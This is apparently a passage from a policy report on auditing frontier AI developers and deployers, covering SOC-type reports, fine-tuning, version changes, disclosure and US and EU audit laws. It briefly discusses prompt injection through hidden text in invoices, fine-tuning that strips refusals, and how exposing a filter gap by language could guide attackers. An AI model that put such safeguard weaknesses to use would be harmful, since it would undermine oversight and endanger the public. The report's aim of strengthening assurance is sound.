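The insurer or the vendor can test all of these, but some results mean little without facts that only the developer has. If the agent resists 300 invoices with hidden text, the insurer still does not know which attacks succeeded against the model in the developer's own tests. A drill can show that the vendor's software reacts when monitoring halts the agent, but not how often the monitoring would detect a real problem. OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss issues, that coverage depends on how the customer connects to the model, and that a halt does not undo earlier actions. It also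 says that its alerts are not a complete audit history, so the vendor has to keep its own records.

Only the developer or the platform can know whether the model in service is the one that went through the release tests, or whether someone switched a safeguard off for a week. A deployer cannot get this evidence through its own efforts, which is the best argument for a developer's safety report.

The CUEC list would need frequent revision. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* applied the company's high-risk requirements only where a model's output reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current requirements cover any recommendation that someone uses to decide an individual's claim, even if the claimant never sees the output. An insurer using a CUEC list from before the change could have skipped reviews that Anthropic now requires.

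### Leaving the examined system

A deployer can follow every CUEC and still be using something that the auditor never examined. The most obvious way this can happen is fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. If the vendor fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old claims, the developer's release tests will not have covered the resulting model. It may handle claims better but also be unintentionally more likely to follow instructions in an invoice.

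CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for carrying it out. That division makes sense only if the model developer can check the result. The model developer could require every fine-tuned model to pass a fixed set of safety tests before it goes into service, and an auditor could examine that control without examining each customer's model. If the model developer has no such control, the auditor's scope should expressly exclude fine-tuned models, and the vendor would need its own tests.

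Version changes are more common and easier to overlook. The CPA.com AI Working Group, convened by the AICPA's technology subsidiary, tells buyers in its *AI solution due diligence guide for accounting firms* (2025) to ask vendors how they handle new model releases, and to look for evidence of testing and a controlled rollout rather than the answer "we swap it in when it's available". The claims vendor could rerun 300 old claims on each new version before switching. Even if it found no wrong decisions, the error rate could be as high as about 1%, or 1,200 claims a year, so the insurer should watch the first weeks closely and be able to go back to the old version.

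The safeguards around a model can also change while the model stays the same. An earlier version of AWS's Bedrock documentation described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review of what customers sent or received. AWS now reserves the right to have people review flagged traffic to some Claude models. A privacy-minded insurer would care about that change but could not learn of it from the model's version number.

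Some customers choose models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI grants exceptions that apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. The claims agent doesn't need this kind of access, but the insurer's security team might want it to test the company's defenses. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical under the company's safety framework and notes that the safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex, its coding tool. A report on "OpenAI's models" would therefore be too vague to rely on. It should identify the model, the product and the access program, so that the insurer can tell which of its uses the report covers.

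The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) direct auditors to examine which events trigger a new audit, such as updates, retraining and shifts in the context of use. Shifts in context matter for deployers because they can happen without any change to the model. If the vendor sold the same agent for medical claims, the old tests on household claims would be poor evidence.

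### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. If the claims vendor runs such a model itself, the developer provides no service. The developer has no user entities, no traffic to monitor and no period of operation for an auditor to test, so the model has no service organization. CoSAI makes the customer fully responsible for the model's safety in this arrangement, including all the filters and monitoring.

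The developer could still commission an examination of the tests it ran before publication, since those tests have already taken place. That evidence becomes less useful once someone modifies the weights, because further training can remove a model's refusals. The developer also cannot recall a flawed version from companies that have already downloaded it.

In return, the vendor controls which version it runs. It can keep the same model for years, and if the developer signs the model cryptographically, the vendor and its auditor could each check directly that the copy is the published one. With a hosted model, the auditor would have to rely on the developer or the platform to know which version was in use.

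A cloud platform can also host an open-weight model. It is then a service organization for the hosting but may provide fewer safeguards. AWS exempts four open-weight OpenAI models from its rule on keeping flagged traffic. If the vendor's system description mentioned only "an OpenAI model on Bedrock", the insurer could not tell whether that rule applied.

### When the auditor needs a SOC 1 report

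The insurer's financial auditor has a narrower interest in the agent. Suppose the agent pays 84,000 claims a year by itself, at an average of $700, or $58.8 million in total. The auditor needs evidence that the claims were real, that the policies were in force, and that the insurer paid and recorded the right amount once for each claim. If the insurer's own staff compare payments with the claim files, the auditor may be able to get this evidence by testing their work. Otherwise, the natural source is a Type 2 SOC 1 report on the vendor, with control objectives that cover these points.

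A safety report on the developer would not replace a report on the controls that affect an insurer's accounts. If a software fault made the insurer's AI agent pay 1% of $58.8 million in claims twice, the insurer would lose $588,000, and the model could still have passed every test for dangerous capabilities. The agent might also estimate what the insurer will owe on unsettled claims. If those estimates were 8% too low on a true liability of $90 million, the accounts would understate it by $7.2 million, an error that safety evaluations do not test for. Conversely, a model that helps a stranger make a weapon may have no effect on the insurer's accounts.

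The auditor would probably not need a SOC 1 report from the developer either, because the developer supplies text in response to text and does not process the insurer's payments. The auditor's concern is whether the vendor and the insurer check that text before any payment goes out.

The light testing that auditors can give other automated controls does not suit the agent, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. One correct payment would be weak evidence about the other 83,999. The auditor could rely more on the ordinary code around the model, such as the $2,000 limit and the checks for a policy in force and for duplicate payments. The CPA.com guide gives buyers a similar reason to ask where a vendor uses fixed logic and where it uses generative AI.

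### What buyers ask for now

Published guidance suggests that buyers mostly ask about data and security. The CPA.com guide recommends that buyers get a SOC 2 report, preferably Type 2, that covers the specific product, and check which suppliers the report carves out. Buyers should also understand the vendor's agreement with the company that operates the model, which may not be the company that developed it. The guide's list of documents to request includes incident reports and a summary of accuracy tests, but nothing about whether the developer followed its safety framework.

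As minimum evidence, CoSAI expects SOC 2 Type 2 reports from cloud platforms and agent providers. From model developers, it expects documents such as model cards, training data documentation and adversarial test results, which an auditor need not have checked. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines say that auditors should obtain attestation reports if the developer has them and confirm that the scope includes the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. KPMG says that readers of SOC 2 reports should also check which locations the report covers. This is relevant to Bedrock because AWS warns that its services may vary by region.

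Corporate customers also object to some safeguards. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, an analyst's commentary, complains that AWS introduced data retention for certain models without warning when it released them, leaving customers' lawyers no time to review it. Retention helps catch misuse, but for an insurer it also creates another copy of claimants' data.

These sources are guides and opinions, not records of what buyers asked for, so they are weak evidence of how many buyers would read a safety report if one existed. They do suggest that a developer would not lose many sales today for lack of one. That supports the sceptics' worry that buyers would reward a developer more for having a report than for the report's quality.

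### How much to disclose

The detail that makes a safety report useful to a deployer can also help an attacker. Suppose the auditor finds that the developer's filter for biological requests missed everything in one language for three weeks. A deployer whose customers use that language would want to check its records from that period. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen would learn that unusual languages are worth trying. Exact miss rates by topic would help an attacker even more. A fault the developer has fixed is safer to describe than a weakness that remains in the model.

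The usual answer is to restrict the report's use, which suits a payroll processor with 300 clients. But an AI developer might have 100,000 business customers, many of whom signed up online with a credit card. If five people at each could read the report, it would have half a million potential readers, some of whom might be attackers. The restriction could also exclude the insurer, whose contract is with the vendor.

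The developer could limit the full report to cloud platforms, large vendors and their auditors, under confidentiality agreements, and publish a short version like a SOC 3 report. The vendor's auditor could then test whether the vendor operates the CUECs listed in the developer's report and include the result in the vendor's own report. The insurer would learn the result without seeing which attacks had worked.

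Exceptions would still be awkward to report. If safety reports had to list them all, as ISAE 3402 reports do, the auditor could not omit one that was dangerous to disclose. The auditor might instead describe the language fault only as "the filter did not run on some requests for three weeks". Every deployer would then have to ask the developer whether any of those requests came from its own customers, and the developer would have to decide whom to tell.

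## What one report could give regulators

A developer can tell a regulator things that it could not safely tell 100,000 customers, such as the details of a faulty filter, because the regulator can keep them confidential. The law can also give the regulator the power to demand the underlying records. A customer who is unhappy with a report can buy from another company, but a regulator has to decide whether the developer broke the law and may have to explain to the public why the law was not strict enough. A report that covers only compliance would help with that decision but not much with the explanation.

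Illinois is the only US state that has passed a law requiring frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, and New York relies on disclosure.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with section 10 of the Act. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The requirement takes effect for each company on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the annual audit as a significant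 step beyond the California and New York laws.

Section 10 requires the developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The audit therefore covers internal models, which the developers' current SOC 2 reports probably leave out.

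The developer still sets the thresholds, so it could comply fully with a framework that is too weak. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deployment, but an auditor could confirm that the review happened without judging whether its conclusion was right.

The audit also leaves out some of the developer's legal duties. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but that deadline is in section 15, so an auditor who found that a developer had taken ten days would not clearly have to include the delay in the audit report.

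The Act does not name a level of assurance. It requires the auditor to describe whether the developer "substantially complied" and to work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". US accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which do not fit a weapons test. An accountant would most naturally use AT-C 315, the AICPA's section on compliance with laws and other specified requirements, together with AT-C 105 and 205. Accountants may not perform a review on compliance with laws, so an accountant who gives an opinion would have to give reasonable assurance. But the Act does not require the auditor to be an accountant, and another kind of firm might interview staff for two weeks and consider that best practice. Until the attorney general or a court interprets the Act's phrase, two developers could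 publish audits of very different depth.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, which an accounting firm could acquire by hiring or subcontracting. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that promotes a developer's tools to large companies, as Accenture does for Anthropic, could audit that developer.

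**Access.** The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and forbid taking notes or keeping copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make the audit hard to check afterward. An accountant has to keep enough documentation for another experienced accountant to understand the work, and missing working papers are part of why the Delve dispute is so hard to settle.

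Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can request access to the report, but the Act subjects that access to redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which implies that officials will sometimes have them. Without an unredacted copy, a regulator could have little more than the public does.

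The SOC 2 reports that developers buy now would not satisfy the Illinois Act, because they cover the wrong subject and restrict who may read them. An examination of compliance with section 10, written for general use, would nearly satisfy it. The Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority, along with recommendations, the names of the people who did the audit, and their conflicts of interest. An accountant could easily add most of this. A SOC-type report would include more exceptions than the Act requires, since the Act covers only material deviations.

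The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The same maximums apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, and a critical audit report would give the attorney general evidence of the violation. A developer that expects a bad report therefore has some reason to prefer a lenient auditor, or to skip the audit and pay the penalty.

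### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to have anyone check these. In September 2026, the state added two laws about those who do such checks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

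SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI models. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A developer might do so anyway, because the audit would be relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sued the developer for harm.

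AB 1405 regulates a wider group. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first join a state registry. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor cannot evaluate its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Its report must state the scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in access. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

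For supporters of extending SOC reports, the most useful part of AB 1405 is its exemption for licensed accountants. A registered auditor who is also a licensed accountant meets the law's reporting and independence requirements by following the AICPA's attestation standards and code of conduct, as long as the report addresses the required subject. California therefore already accepts an examination under the AICPA's rules as a valid AI audit. It also accepts the profession's own enforcement, because complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy. The board warned that, under a 2025 version of the bill, coordinating the two sets of responsibilities could add costs, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

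The exemption does not settle what an accountant should test. Both laws define a covered audit in terms of compliance with state law, and the relevant state law, SB 53, mostly requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. Under that version, someone other than the developer could have set a stricter standard for the auditor to use, but the final law dropped that provision.

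### The November recommendations

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up this work. The criteria for verification organizations are now due by May 1, 2027, and key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also convened experts to consider whether verifiers should work inside the labs and whether developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments should require outside verification, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

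On November 18, Newsom released recommendations from four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The most important for auditors is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards, with mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts also proposed giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

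A state baseline would make a compliance audit more useful. If the law required a filter to block at least 99% of requests on a confidential list of dangerous questions that the state maintained, an accountant with technical help could test that and give reasonable assurance. The state would decide whether 99% is safe enough, much as a regulator can set the control objectives in an ISAE 3402 report. Accountants would not have to make that judgment, which is the part of the work they are least qualified to do. The state would need its own experts to write the list and keep it up to date.

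CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported a further proposal for the state to license verification organizations. The state could revoke the licenses of those that lost their independence or expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. State assignment would reduce that pressure.

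None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

### New York, the White House accord and the EU

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same core template as the California and Illinois laws, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The RAISE Act does not include the audit that Illinois requires. New York's regulators will receive the developer's own account, so a SOC-type report would be voluntary supporting evidence there, as it would be under California's SB 53.

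The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that hires a weak auditor, or none, breaks no law. The accord is also hard to credit for the outside assessments that developers have arranged since, because Anthropic had announced Accenture's role about two weeks earlier, after the year's hacking incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) likewise links the chief executives' promises of independent evaluation to those incidents.

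The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 does not require an independent audit of these measures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

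The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, goes a little further. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Each year, the developers themselves assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they followed it. They send their reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish a summary only if that is necessary to manage the risks.

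A SOC-type examination could support the yearly assessment of whether the developer followed its framework. It would not replace the outside evaluators under the code, because they have to test the model and an accountant would mostly test the company. The Commission also keeps stronger powers. It can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's programming interface or source code.

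| Law | Who must have an audit | Measured against | By whom | Level of assurance | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Section 10 and the developer's own framework | A competent third party | Not stated | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | The public sees the developer's own documents |
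| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | State law, if a company chooses an audit | A designated or registered auditor | Not stated, but accountants follow AICPA standards | The audited company |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | The public and the state see the developer's own documents |
| EU AI Act and code | Nobody, but code signatories usually need outside model tests | The code's rules on systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators | Not stated | The AI Office, and sometimes the public |

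### What happened when the EU required audits of platforms

The EU has more experience regulating online platforms than AI developers. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, which include assessing systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

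The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterward, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or justify doing something else.

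The detailed rules, set out in 2023 in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require reasonable assurance, the same level as a SOC examination, but do not tie auditors to one professional standard. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Accounting firms such as EY, which examined Google and Meta, used ISAE 3000. Some examiners were not accounting firms, including FTI Consulting, a consultancy that examined X, and Holistic AI, an AI governance specialist that examined Wikipedia.

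The first round of audits showed some difficulties that an AI audit would share. Auditors reach a conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms therefore received a negative opinion even though they met most of their obligations. A platform with 80 obligations and an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would have a 55% chance of a negative opinion. When most companies can expect a negative opinion, it does not help a regulator decide which one to investigate, so the Commission has to read the separate conclusions.

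The auditors also needed benchmarks for words like "effective" and "timely". The regulation requires each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and some of the published reports rely on the company's definitions. SOC 1 reports have the same problem, but here the reader is a regulator. A law that requires reasonable assurance does not create a common test for adequacy if each company can supply its own.

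Some auditors also gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. This caution is understandable, but it made the reports less useful on the Commission's main concerns. The Commission did not depend on the reports to find problems, since it had opened its first cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta before the first ones came out. The reports were probably more useful for the many ordinary obligations that the Commission had no time to check.

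### How EU bank supervisors treat a supplier's report

EU financial rules cover an even closer case, in which a regulated firm depends on a supplier that has its own SOC reports. A bank that runs its payments on a cloud platform cannot easily inspect the data centers, and the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (2019) allow it to use certificates and third-party audit reports from the supplier. For critical or important functions, the bank must assess whether these are sufficient and should not rely solely on them over time.

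The guidelines permit this use of reports only under conditions, which include the following:

- The report covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified, and later editions will continue to cover them.
- The bank reads the report thoroughly and checks that it is not out of date.
- The auditor is suitably qualified and tested whether the key controls worked, which rules out a Type 1 report.
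- The bank's contract lets it request a wider scope, within reason.
- The bank keeps the right to carry out its own audit of critical functions.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has governed financial firms' technology suppliers since January 2025, and its supporting rules keep the same basic approach. Firms can also pool their audits, so that 30 banks send one team to a cloud company instead of 30 separate teams. EU supervisors can go beyond reports by designating a technology company as critical to the financial sector and overseeing it directly.

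An AI regulator could copy most of this. It would accept an accountant's report on routine matters, such as whether the release system blocked models that lacked final test results, and save its own specialists for the tests themselves. The condition about requesting a wider scope would be harder to apply to deployers. A cloud company can negotiate with a large bank, but a developer could not adjust its examination for each of 100,000 customers. A regulator or a pool of large deployers could request a wider scope for all of them.

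This approach also partly addresses the sceptics' concerns, because inspections can expose careless auditors. But if no bank ever uses its contractual right to inspect, the supplier's report is in practice the only evidence.

### One examination for several laws

In principle, a frontier developer could extend the SOC 2+ approach to the laws of Illinois, California and the EU. For example, if Illinois law produced 60 testable requirements and the EU code 70, and 40 were common to both, a combined examination would test 90 requirements instead of 130. These numbers are invented, but the three state laws share much of their structure, so their requirements should overlap heavily.

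The EU and Illinois requirements differ mostly in scope and timing. For a hypothetical developer with two models above 10²⁶ operations and three between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the EU rules would presumptively cover all five, and Illinois law only the two largest. The EU code also counts harmful manipulation of people among its main risks, but the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. A combined report would have to use the wider scope and show which findings count for which law. The code also expects a report on each model around its release, which an annual audit could not supply.

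Illinois lets a developer stop the auditor from keeping copies, while California will require a registered auditor to keep the documentation behind its results for ten years. A developer that wanted one audit for both states would have to let the auditor keep that documentation. The auditor would also have to join California's registry, and its report would have to be suitable for publication in Illinois.

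Each law makes some allowance for other regimes, but these allowances do not fit together well. SB 813 requires the state to align its criteria with existing assurance standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal regime designated by its agency if that regime requires equivalent independent audits, including audits of incident reporting, but it makes no such provision for California's or the EU's rules. No federal law seems to meet Illinois's conditions, and the White House accord could hardly do so, because it is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document that requires anything.

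FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, shows what makes recognition work. A cloud company goes through one assessment, and a 2022 law requires every federal agency to presume that the assessment is adequate when deciding whether to authorize the service, though the agency head remains responsible for the agency's security. The presumption is reasonable because every agency uses the same baselines, drawn from NIST 800-53, and the same program recognizes the assessors.

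FedRAMP relies less on SOC 2. Under its established process, a cloud company with a clean SOC 2 report still needs an assessment against the FedRAMP baseline, although it can reuse much of the evidence. FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that the program began piloting in March 2025, treated existing SOC 2 work as an advantage for applicants. This limited use makes sense because the provider chose the controls that the report covers. An AI regulator could accept a developer's SOC 2 report as evidence about access to the weights, but not as proof of anything about the model.

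Illinois, California and the EU would need common criteria, an agreed level of assurance and some way to check each other's auditors before they could recognize one another's audits. They would also need to share unredacted findings. The Illinois Act lets officials send incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but it has no matching provision for audit reports. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, as Jefferson Public Radio reported, but agreeing on what those evaluations should test is much harder.

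The two states could move toward a common report without a new agreement. California's criteria for verification organizations are due eight months before the Illinois audits begin, and Illinois has left "best practices" undefined. If California publishes detailed criteria on time, auditors in Illinois could adopt them. The first Illinois reports in 2028 would then be comparable with one another and with any that California later requires.
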